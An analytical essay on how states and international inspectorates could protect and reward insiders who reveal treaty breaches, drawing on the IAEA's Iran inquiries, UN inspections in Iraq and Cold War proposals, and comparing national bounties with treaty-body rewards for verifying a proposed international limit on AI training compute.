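No general rule of international law requires a government to protect an informant it pays. The 1951 Refugee Convention can help if she leaves her country, but only if she has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group, or political opinion. Prosecution for an ordinary crime does not normally qualify as persecution.

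The engineer could argue that her government would punish her for her political opinion that it should honor the missile agreement. Unusually harsh punishment or a secret trial would support her claim. The reward would complicate it, since officials could reply that she had acted for money and faced prosecution under the kind of law nearly every state has. Her claim would probably be stronger if her government called her a political enemy.

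She might have a stronger claim under the UN Convention against Torture, which forbids its parties to send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture. Her motive for informing and any crime she has committed are irrelevant. This rule would stop a government from returning her, but would not guarantee her permanent residence, an income or a new name.

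The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows the death penalty only for "the most serious crimes". The UN committee that monitors the covenant interprets this to mean intentional killing, and excludes political crimes. Iran is a party to the covenant, and under that interpretation it violated the covenant by executing Shahram Amiri for spying, though the committee has no power to prevent such executions.

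All these protections are hardest to obtain while the engineer is still in her own country. She can't be a refugee until she has left it. If she reached the rival's embassy, local police could not enter without permission. But in a 1950 dispute between Colombia and Peru, the ICJ found no general right for embassies to grant asylum on their own authority. Her government could refuse for years to let her travel from the embassy to the airport.

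## How information from insiders enters treaty verification

If a rival government uses the engineer's report of a hidden rocket plant to claim a breach of the missile agreement, other governments will discount the claim. An inspectorate is more credible because it checks compliance on behalf of all the parties, but it can vouch for her information only after confirming it by other means.

### From the engineer to the inspectors

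Suppose the engineer tells the rival's intelligence service where the plant is, what its casting hall looks like, and what her managers said about leaving it off the declaration. About 400 construction workers know the location, 30 people have been inside the hall, and four could have overheard the managers. The service can give the inspectorate the coordinates at little risk to her. If it also described the hall, her government could narrow the suspects to 30, and if it repeated the managers' remarks, to four. The service will probably keep the remarks to itself, even though they are the only evidence that the omission was deliberate.

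The inspectorate compares the coordinates from the insider with official declarations, satellite images it has bought, and reports from other states. If the evidence points to an undeclared factory, the inspectorate asks the insider's government for an explanation, which also alerts the government that somebody has talked. The inspectorate then asks to visit, takes photographs and samples, and reports to the parties, who decide whether there has been a breach.

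The inspectors never meet the engineer, so they can't ask how she got her information. They may not learn whether she was paid or what the service left out.

The IAEA handles information about nuclear programs in much the same way. Its statute asks member states to supply whatever information they think would help. The IAEA (2009) has acknowledged that it has limited means to verify this information independently. It checks the information against other sources and its own findings, and where possible asks the accused state to respond. It can show that state only what the supplier allows it to share.

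### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons studies

In 2005 the IAEA learned from a member state of documents describing secret Iranian research. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the documents ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They described activities that together looked like work on a nuclear warhead: producing a uranium compound known as green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning a missile's nose to carry a new payload.

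Agency staff questioned the member state about its forensic tests on the documents and the underlying sources. More than ten states provided further information, including records of purchases, travel and payments. The agency could examine some of this information directly, which implies that it had to take other parts on trust.

The agency also found and questioned people on its own. A member of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network told it in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. Staff also met a foreign explosives expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. They established in three separate ways, including his own account, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

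In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency judged its information on Iran's possible nuclear weapons work to be "overall, credible", because it was consistent about the technology, the people and the dates. The material came from ten or more states, so its consistency is meaningful, but a careful forger would also aim for consistency. Outsiders can't tell how many of those states were relying on the same source. Mistaking repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation had helped the story told by Curveball, an Iraqi defector, survive.

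### What an unnamed source costs

Iran saw some of the material between February and May 2008 and replied with a 117-page assessment. It confirmed some names of people, places and organizations, but called the documents forged and the data fabricated. The real names did not prove much, because a forger would have used them too.

Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that his government had seen only "unauthenticated copies", DefenceTalk reported. His complaint had some merit, because the IAEA said in its May 2008 report on Iran that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorized to give Iran copies. Iran therefore could not test the paper, ink or signatures, and neither could the agency where it had no originals.

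Soltanieh also argued that missiles and explosives had nothing to do with nuclear activities. This objection was serious at first, because the IAEA's ordinary safeguards concern nuclear material. It weakened in June 2010, when the Security Council ordered Iran to give the agency access to the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested.

Critics thought the agency had been too trusting. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) pointed out that the documents lacked the security markings and seals expected on secret papers. It contrasted the agency's lack of concern with its treatment of the Niger uranium documents, which the agency had exposed as forgeries by comparing their form, contents and signatures with related correspondence. Missing markings are a reason for suspicion, but an intelligence service might have removed them because a stamp or copy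 number could show which office the leak came from. An outsider looking at the copy can't tell whether the markings were removed to protect a source or were missing because the document was forged.

The source is still disputed. Some press accounts describe an Iranian whom German intelligence had recruited, and others describe an exile opposition group that, like the Iraqi National Congress, wanted its government overthrown.

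Other governments accused the IAEA of hiding evidence against Iran. The agency's head called the accusation "politically motivated and totally baseless" in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* and said that the board had received everything that had passed the agency's checks. Iran, meanwhile, complained that the agency was disclosing too much. In a statement on the IAEA website, it objected that reports listing its centrifuges and nuclear material reached an American research institute almost as soon as the agency issued them. If an inspectorate leaks information, states will be slower to let its inspectors in, and informants may be afraid to approach it.

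### The 2015 assessment

On 14 July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with six world powers and agreed to a timetable for answering the IAEA's questions. The *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (IAEA, 2015) describes the procedure. Iran submitted written explanations in August. In September the agency replied on each of twelve subjects, listing the original indications, what it had learned since 2011, and what it still wanted to know. Meetings and visits followed, and the agency finished the assessment in December.

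| What the information indicated | How the agency checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three workshops made parts for the missile project | Watched videos of all three and visited two | The workshops were those in the documents, with matching capabilities |
| A foreign weapons expert helped with explosives | Questioned him and Iran | Iran confirmed his stay but said he worked on tiny diamonds |
| Iran put a large explosives chamber in a building at Parchin in 2000 | Satellite images, a visit and samples | The chamber was not there, but the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building |
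| Iran modeled a nuclear explosive on computers | Compared the information with published Iranian research | It had done so, though the calculations were incomplete |
| Iran designed a firing system for the warhead | Received nothing new after 2011 | No separate finding |

The workshops are better evidence than the names because their equipment also matched. But a visit twelve years later could show only that the workshops were able to make such parts.

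At Parchin, the agency had to wait more than three and a half years after first asking to visit. In the meantime, satellite images showed Iran covering the main building, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for explosives, but samples from the building contained no trace of those chemicals. They did contain two particles of processed uranium, too few to establish anything. The agency concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" verification.

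Some of the earlier information turned out to be wrong or weak. In 2011 the agency had said that a large explosives test took place in the region of Marivan, a town near the Iraqi border. It now concluded that "Marivan" was the name of a test site somewhere else. It also downgraded one indication that Iran had made a neutron source for a weapon. An informant can easily make this kind of mistake about a location, since they may know what colleagues call a place without knowing where it is.

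The agency found that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some work continued afterward, but none of it went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency found no credible indications of such work after 2009.

The board then adopted a resolution on the assessment (World Nuclear News, *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*, 2015) and ended its inquiry into these questions. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that on most of the twelve subjects the agency had only repeated its 2011 evidence. This objection is largely fair. The nuclear deal depended on finishing the assessment by the end of the year, so Iran had to take part but didn't have to give convincing answers.

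In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran, which helped reopen the inquiry. When Israel presented the archive, the IAEA (2018) at first only restated its 2015 conclusions. But the records and other information led inspectors to undeclared sites, including Marivan, and they found uranium particles at three of them. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s, although in 2015 it had found no indication of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had already admitted.

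On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, but an Iranian insider would still have reason to wonder whether talking to neutral inspectors is much safer than talking to a foreign government.

### Questioning Iraq's scientists

Inspectors can avoid some of these problems by speaking to the insider directly. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and met UN inspectors there. Iraq's government did not know what he would tell them, so it hurriedly led inspectors to boxes of documents at a chicken farm and admitted to more work on biological weapons. Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which turned out to be essentially true. He went home in February 1996 after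 being promised a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

The Security Council tried to make such conversations possible without a defection. Resolution 1441, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), gave inspectors the right to a list of everyone who had worked on Iraq's weapons programs. Inspectors could question anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their families to leave. The resolution also asked other states to suggest whom to interview, so an intelligence service could point inspectors to a useful witness without explaining how it knew of him.

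The power was hard to use. By late January 2003, inspectors had asked 16 Iraqis for private interviews and held none, according to the IAEA (2003). Two men asked in the previous few days had each insisted on a witness. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 14 private interviews out of 54 requested by March. None appears to have taken place abroad.

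The United States wanted the inspectors to take scientists out of Iraq, and some American officials favored doing so by force. Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspection commission, replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody", and said his commission was not "a defection agency", according to *Spiriting away scientists* (Nadis). He told the Security Council that the practical arrangements would need careful study (RFE/RL, 2002). Mohamed ElBaradei was more willing, and told reporters that the IAEA would not hesitate to interview people abroad if necessary, according to Dawn.

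Blix had good reason to be careful. American intelligence had used the previous UN inspectorate in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's communications, and the inspectorate's reputation suffered badly when this became public. A scientist flown out at Washington's request would have looked like an American source, and any relatives left behind would have been in danger. But his caution also left scientists in Baghdad, where they had strong reason to repeat the government's account.

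The visas that senators proposed for Iraqi scientists would have solved part of this problem. In October 2002, a letter published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) urged support for the first version of the bill, which passed the Senate but not the House. Senator Patrick Leahy explained in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003) that the second version responded to scientists' refusal to speak privately, which many observers attributed to fear of execution.

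The U.S. Congress's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons and had important, reliable information. Relatives would not have counted toward the limit, and the Attorney General could have included family members beyond spouses, children and parents, which would have suited scientists who worried about brothers or cousins. But admission would have been temporary at first, and permanent residence would have depended on a decision no court could review.

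The bill would also have compromised the inspectors' independence. An applicant had to be willing to inform the United States and then answer all its questions, but needed only to be someone who "may be willing" to inform the UN or the IAEA. His testimony would therefore have gone to a government preparing for war, whether or not the inspectors heard it.

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, a day after the American attack began (Agres, 2003, *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*). It went to a House committee four days later and never became law. In June, Blix reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programs (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). A scientist who truthfully told inspectors in private that Iraq had not done so would have given them the information they most needed, but he might have struggled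 to convince American officials that it was the important information the visa required.

### What treaties protect

Iraq received these terms after losing a war, and states that negotiate freely usually accept much less intrusive ones. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, inspectors may interview staff at a site only with representatives of the inspected state present.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union relied instead on national technical means. Article XII let each side monitor the other with its own equipment, in line with international law. Neither side could interfere with that monitoring or deliberately conceal activities from it, but neither had to change its existing construction practices. If the engineer's missile agreement had the same clause, her government would breach it by blinding the rival's satellites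 but not by arresting her. The government might also defend putting the plant inside a hill by showing that it had always built such factories that way.

This approach works for things that satellites can see, such as the large radar near Krasnoyarsk that American satellites spotted in 1983. Moscow admitted six years later that the radar violated the treaty. The approach works badly for laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, also opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program in breach of it. Western governments understood the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. They raised the matter privately with Soviet leaders and were allowed to visit several sites in 1991. Their hosts denied everything, and Russia acknowledged the program only in 1992.

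Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued openly about the role of spying in requests for inspections. The United States wanted any state to be able to base a request on its own intelligence. China wanted requests to rest on the treaty's international network of sensors, and feared that states would use national technical means as a cover for espionage. Under the 1996 compromise, a request may rely on data from the network, on "technical information" that a state has gathered in line with international law, or on both. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection.

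When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it declared its opposition to the use of "espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty. Iran went further, declaring that national technical means did not include information from either. The treaty's text appears to support both states on inspection requests, because a technician's account of a secret test is not technical information gathered by a monitoring system. But a state may still ask another to clarify anything that raises concern about compliance, whatever the source of that concern. A state could also use a tip to decide where to point its satellites, then use the images to support an inspection request. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has tested these rules in a real case.

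### Reports from citizens

Other writers wanted insiders to report directly to an international body. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, led a study published in 1958 as *Inspection for Disarmament*. Teams in the study worked out how they would hide forbidden weapons production from inspectors. Small workshops were hard to find, but the people who worked in them would know what they were making. The study therefore proposed "inspection by the people", in which governments would publicly back the treaty and citizens would report violations to the inspectorate.

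Grenville Clark, a lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, wrote the idea into a draft legal code the same year. *World Peace Through World Law* proposed a stronger United Nations to enforce complete disarmament. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it to a UN inspection service. No country could punish informants, and the General Assembly would set rules for rewarding them and granting asylum to them and their families. Their scheme is the closest of these proposals to a treaty-body reward. Under it, the engineer would have broken the law by staying silent rather than by reporting.

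Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, described such rewards in his 1961 story "The Voice of the Dolphins". In the story, scientists in Vienna credit dolphins with advice that helps the great powers disarm, and large payments encourage people to expose hidden violations. Such a reward would be most persuasive if each government funded it for reports of its own violations. A government would never have to pay if it kept its promises, and refusing to make the offer would look as if it were hiding violations.

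Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, revived the idea of citizen reporting in the 1990s under the name "societal verification". He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every member to pass a law making it the right and duty of citizens to report violations. He expected scientists to play a special part because they are well placed to notice secret projects in their own fields.

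| Proposal | Who could report | Who would pay | Main problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melman, 1958 | Anyone, especially people with technical jobs | Payment was not central | Inspectors may miss small workshops |
| Clark and Sohn, 1958 | Any person | The United Nations | Informants face punishment at home |
| Szilard, 1961 | Citizens of the disarming states | The disarming governments | Insiders take a large risk for no gain |
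| Rotblat, 1993 | Any citizen, with a special role for scientists | Nobody, since reporting is a duty | The law treats reporting as treason |

All four proposals are weakest in police states, where verification is most needed. A police state could pass Rotblat's law, then watch everyone who visited the inspectorate's office. It could also order loyal citizens to submit hundreds of false reports. The asylum Clark and Sohn proposed would help an informant only after she had crossed the border.

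Rotblat saw this danger in the case of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center who described its secret weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where he served 18 years in prison. Rotblat campaigned for his release. But Vanunu had no treaty breach to report, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even a neutral inspectorate with money for rewards would have had no grounds to pay him.

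## National bounties and treaty-body rewards for AI insiders

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, so an AI insider, like Vanunu, would have no treaty breach to report.

No state appears to have publicly offered a reward for information on a foreign AI program either. The closest American offers concern hacking. According to VOA's *Bringing Chinese Hackers to Justice*, the March 2025 offer on ten accused Chinese hackers also sought information on i-Soon, the technology company that employed eight of them. *US Offers $10M Bounty for Accused Chinese Hacker* (Tomas, 2026) describes a similar offer from October 2026. A person could claim a reward for explaining how i-Soon breaks into computers, but not for explaining how the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trains its models.

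The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. In September 2026 they set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue, which both governments said was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). As of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An inspector could not check compliance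 with these agreements because they include no numerical limits and no list of sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a stricter draft agreement, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that brings AI much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

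### What an insider could add to chip counts and power meters

Satellites can reliably find a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs a large and unusual cooling plant. Smaller sites are harder to find, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A center with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

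The table combines their findings with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly each cluster could reach the draft's training limit.

| Computing power | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | What someone outside could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | About 2.8 hours | A huge site that is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | A large cooling plant, unless the owner disguises it |
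| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Ordinary commercial cooling equipment |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | A 12-meter container |

A government could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks with a data center that satellites would probably miss. It might also be able to get the chips unnoticed. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for.

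A construction worker, chip supplier or accountant could reveal a hidden data center without knowing anything about AI. A false declaration is harder to expose. If a laboratory tells inspectors that it is using its chips to answer customers' questions when it is training a forbidden model on them, a power meter shows that the chips are busy but may not show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists the people who might know: the researchers involved, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who tampered with the monitoring equipment.

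Forbidden research may leave even less physical evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading AI models were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers often need more chips to test whether an idea works at a large scale, which would make them easier to detect, but they may have made most of the discovery by then.

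Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to detect covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, unlike many proposed ways of monitoring chips. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include whistleblower protection.

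Researchers disagree about how well whistleblowing would work for small sites. Scher and colleagues rate it "very useful" for international verification of clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten warn that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The warning is more convincing, because the high rating is a judgment without supporting data and a 16-chip cluster may need only one or two operators.

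### The case for a national bounty

Suppose an agreement like the draft existed, and one party offered $20 million for evidence that another was breaking it. The case that this would help verify the agreement rests on four premises:

1. Some insiders know about breaches that other monitoring would miss.
2. The bounty persuades some of them to report.
3. Other governments can trust what the bounty produces.
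4. The rival's reaction does not destroy more information than the bounty brings in.

Bounties depend on insiders who know about a secret project, and automation could leave fewer of them. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect, and a bounty gives software no incentive to report. A government could also restrict a secret project to a few loyal people.

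Supporters can reply that AI projects still involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for a version of Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that such lists probably leave out builders, suppliers and maintenance staff, who may keep their jobs even if AI replaces the engineers. This is a good reply for hidden data centers but a poor one for forbidden research that two people and an AI system could do on eight chips.

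It is less certain whether insiders would respond to a bounty. Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, so money may not tempt the people who know the most. In China they may also be unable to leave. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* says that in March 2025 Beijing had reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States.

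These accounts of the 2026 limits all rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another. But the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes published investment rules, in effect since 1 July 2026, that also restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad. An offer of relocation is of little use to a researcher whose employer has her passport, and asking for the passport back soon after a leak could make her a suspect.

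Supporters of a bounty can answer that technicians and suppliers earn less and may travel more freely. Some insiders may also be frightened of what they are building, and for them the reward only has to be large enough that they can afford to report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found just one case in which money might have been the only motive. This is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a process that could have paid them. The study also cites a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. But reporting an employer to one's own authorities is much safer than reporting one's government to a rival, so a bounty seems more likely to attract a foreign chip supplier than a researcher in Beijing.

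Even if an insider came forward, other governments would discount the evidence, as they would any accusation from a rival. Digital evidence is also easy to forge. Training logs are text files, and an AI system could write a thousand plausible pages of them in an afternoon.

Inspectors can meet this objection by checking the tip rather than trusting it. If the informant gives an address, inspectors can look for chips there. If the informant reports that a laboratory lied about a training run, inspectors can rerun the calculations the laboratory declared and compare the results. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that someone can independently confirm. These checks require a right to inspect, which a bounty can't provide. Without that right, other governments have to take the payer's word.

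### When a bounty makes detection less likely

The rival's reaction is the hardest part of the argument to defend. If *n* people know about a breach, and each independently has a chance *r* of reporting it, then

*P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

A bounty is meant to raise *r*, but it also gives the rival a reason to reduce *n*. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
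|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| A bounty, with no reaction | 200 | 0.3% | 45% |
| A bounty, after which the state cuts the project to 50 people | 50 | 0.3% | 14% |
| No bounty, but regular private meetings with inspectors | 200 | 1% | 87% |

Here the bounty triples each person's willingness to report, but the breach is still less likely to come out because the state has let fewer people know the secret. The bounty would help only if the project needed at least 67 people who knew it. Real insiders don't decide independently, since the arrest of one would frighten the others.

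A supporter could argue that much of the damage may already have happened, since China seems to have restricted its researchers without any public bounty. A smaller secret project would also progress more slowly, which is useful if the project is forbidden.

Those are fair points, but the last row of the table shows a larger possible loss. Inspectors can meet employees regularly and privately only if the employees' government agrees. A government might well refuse if a rival is offering its staff $20 million. It could also stop laboratories from naming contributors or publishing the data center details that Epoch AI has used to find sites. A public offer can provoke heavier surveillance, which would also lower *r*.

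A bounty does the least damage when there is no agreement, because there are no inspections or private meetings to lose. But without an agreement there is also no breach to reveal, so the bounty can only gather intelligence.

### The mirror test

Suppose a Chinese engineer gives the US government the address, purchase records and training logs of a data center that China should have declared under an agreement. The US government pays her $5 million and calls this verification. Anyone who thinks she helped to verify the agreement should say the same of an American engineer who sells the Chinese government equivalent records of an undeclared American data center for $5 million.

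Unless Congress had changed the law to fit the agreement, the American could face several charges:

- Economic espionage, if the records contained trade secrets and she knew that giving them to Beijing would benefit China. The maximum sentence is 15 years.
- Delivering national defense information to a foreign government, if the data center belonged to a military or intelligence project. This can bring life imprisonment.
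- Breaking export controls, if the records included controlled technology. A willful violation can bring 20 years.
- Acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, if she agreed to follow Beijing's instructions, for example by copying files it asked for. The maximum is 10 years.

An insider probably could not defend against any of these charges by showing that the United States had broken its promise. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking secrets about the company's AI data centers to benefit China. Ding was not exposing a treaty breach, but someone trying to prove that a company had hidden an AI cluster would also need records of how it builds and runs its clusters.

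American law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. It does not protect someone who reveals one to the Chinese government or an international inspectorate. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign inspector can also count as an export, even if the inspector is in the United States. A treaty-body reward would therefore also fail the mirror test until Congress changed these laws.

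An American official could argue that the two engineers are in different positions because the American could go to Congress, an inspector general or a newspaper, while the Chinese engineer has no comparable choice. This difference is important and may make the Chinese engineer's decision easier to justify morally. But the American's options might not work for a classified project, and her legal protection is patchy. Since January 2026 California has protected some employees of leading AI developers who report serious risks, but no equivalent federal law exists. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes a bill that senators introduced in May 2025 and later proposed adding to the annual defense bill.

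Washington probably wouldn't accept this distinction either if Beijing drew one in its own favor. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of extracting capabilities from American AI models through proxy accounts. Washington would see a Chinese bounty offered to American AI staff as another attempt to steal AI secrets, whatever Beijing said about verification.

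A blunter defense is that states have always paid foreigners who spy for them and imprisoned their own citizens who spy for others. This defense is consistent, but it treats the bounty as espionage and gives other governments no reason to see it differently.

As written, Scher and colleagues' draft would pass the test. It protects people who report a violation in good faith to the coalition "or a Party", so an American who reported a breach to Beijing would be as safe from prosecution as a Chinese citizen who reported one to Washington. It does not set up cash rewards. Scher and colleagues note that governments could add them, but that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

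### Three ways to pay an AI insider

A state can offer a unilateral bounty without anyone else's agreement. Under mutually permitted bounties, each party could pay the other's citizens for evidence of a breach, and neither party could punish citizens for providing it. An international inspectorate would pay a treaty-body reward.

| | Unilateral bounty | Mutually permitted bounties | Treaty-body reward |
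|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anything the payer wants to know | Breaches of the agreement | Breaches of the agreement |
| Target state's consent | None | Given in advance | Given in advance |
| Credibility | Low until others can check the tip | Somewhat higher, but the payer is still a rival | Highest, if the body can check the tip itself |
| Informant's safety | Depends on secrecy | Legal protection, if her government honors it | Legal protection and a safer way to make contact |
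| Trade secrets | No limit on what the payer takes | Agreed limits that are hard to enforce | Agreed limits and supervised access |
| Risk of escalation | High, because the payer acts alone | Moderate | Lowest, though a finding could still lead to sanctions or force |

Bounties that all parties permit would be fairer than a unilateral one, but easy to abuse. An intelligence service could pay $10 million for a report of a breach that also included the laboratory's latest algorithms. The parties could agree on what an informant may hand over, but the informant would meet alone with an officer who had strong reasons to ask for more. A rich state could also offer far more than a poor one, unless the agreement capped the payments.

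A treaty body could protect both informants and trade secrets better than a national bounty program. Baker and colleagues note that a state might block an employee's messages or film her while she types, and then even Tor would not protect her. They suggest that inspectors secure a building near the laboratory and that the state regularly send relevant employees there. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could identify an informant by how long she stayed.

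An employee could use a computer to read her employer's declarations about her own work. A representative of each side would watch her, but neither could see the screen. She would then tell the inspectors whether the declarations were true. The inspectors could learn that a laboratory had lied about a training run without seeing any of its code. They could see everyone at a laboratory with a few hundred researchers, but they would have to choose whom to see at a company such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

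The web version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article X*, would require the treaty body to accept anonymous reports and protect informants' identities. However, another clause in the 2025 paper weakens this protection by requiring the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report on a secret Chinese project would therefore go to Beijing, perhaps without her name but with details that only a few people could have known. A treaty body that paid informants would need the right to withhold such details from the state they concern.

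A treaty body would also need money for rewards. *Extinction Bounties* proposes a global treaty with rewards funded by fines on dangerous AI projects. Scher suggests awards like the SEC's, which are a share of the penalty. Either could work against a company, but a government running a secret project might pay no fine. The proposed awards for reporting chip smuggling have the same weakness. The parties could instead pay into a fund in advance. One way to divide the cost would be Szilard's idea that each government should finance rewards for exposing its own violations.

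### One undeclared data center

Suppose the 2025 draft is in force, with rewards added, and a government hides 2,000 H100s beneath a refrigerated warehouse. The chips use about 2 megawatts and could reach the training limit in six days. Satellite images show ordinary cooling equipment, and the electricity records look normal because refrigeration also runs day and night. A technician who services the cooling system knows the address and has counted the racks, but does not know what the chips are computing. Her company also works for declared data centers.

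If a rival state has offered a unilateral bounty, the insider can send it photographs through Tor. The rival can confirm that the warehouse exists but can't see inside. It can request an inspection, but the draft treaty requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so her government can block the request if it is one of them. If the rival publishes her photographs, her government will question everyone who services the building. The rival could also sabotage or bomb the warehouse, which the draft allows as a last resort. An attack might stop the training, but it could also destroy the evidence of it.

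If two rival governments permit each other's bounties, an insider who knows of a breach at a warehouse could report it at the rival's embassy, because her government has promised not to punish people who report breaches. But suppose the officer she meets asks about her other customers, and she mentions a military data center. Her government arrests her for revealing that site and says the arrest has nothing to do with the warehouse, while the rival calls it retaliation. Each government has a stake in its own explanation, so other governments may not know which to believe. The rival could respond by no longer protecting its own citizens who report breaches, but that would leave informants in both countries worse off.

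Under the treaty-body design, she tells inspectors about the warehouse during one of her company's routine visits. They check that nobody has declared it, look at satellite images and ask to go in. If they inspected only that building, suspicion would fall on its maintenance staff. The inspectors could hide their interest by visiting several refrigerated warehouses, but the draft allows only 20 such inspections in each country per year, and her government could veto them. This design therefore needs a different voting rule that prevents the suspected state from blocking an inspection of itself.

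If the inspection goes ahead, the insider's government has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. It could erase the training logs in minutes, and the inspectors might then never learn what it had been training. But it would struggle to remove 2,000 chips while inspectors searched every vehicle leaving the site. The chips alone would prove a breach, because the draft agreement bans keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

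The insider's government may still work out who talked and refuse to let her leave. A rival that promised her relocation can do little except protest or try to smuggle her out, and a smuggling attempt could get her killed. Under mutually permitted bounties, the refusal would break the agreement, but a government that has already hidden a data center may be willing to break another promise.

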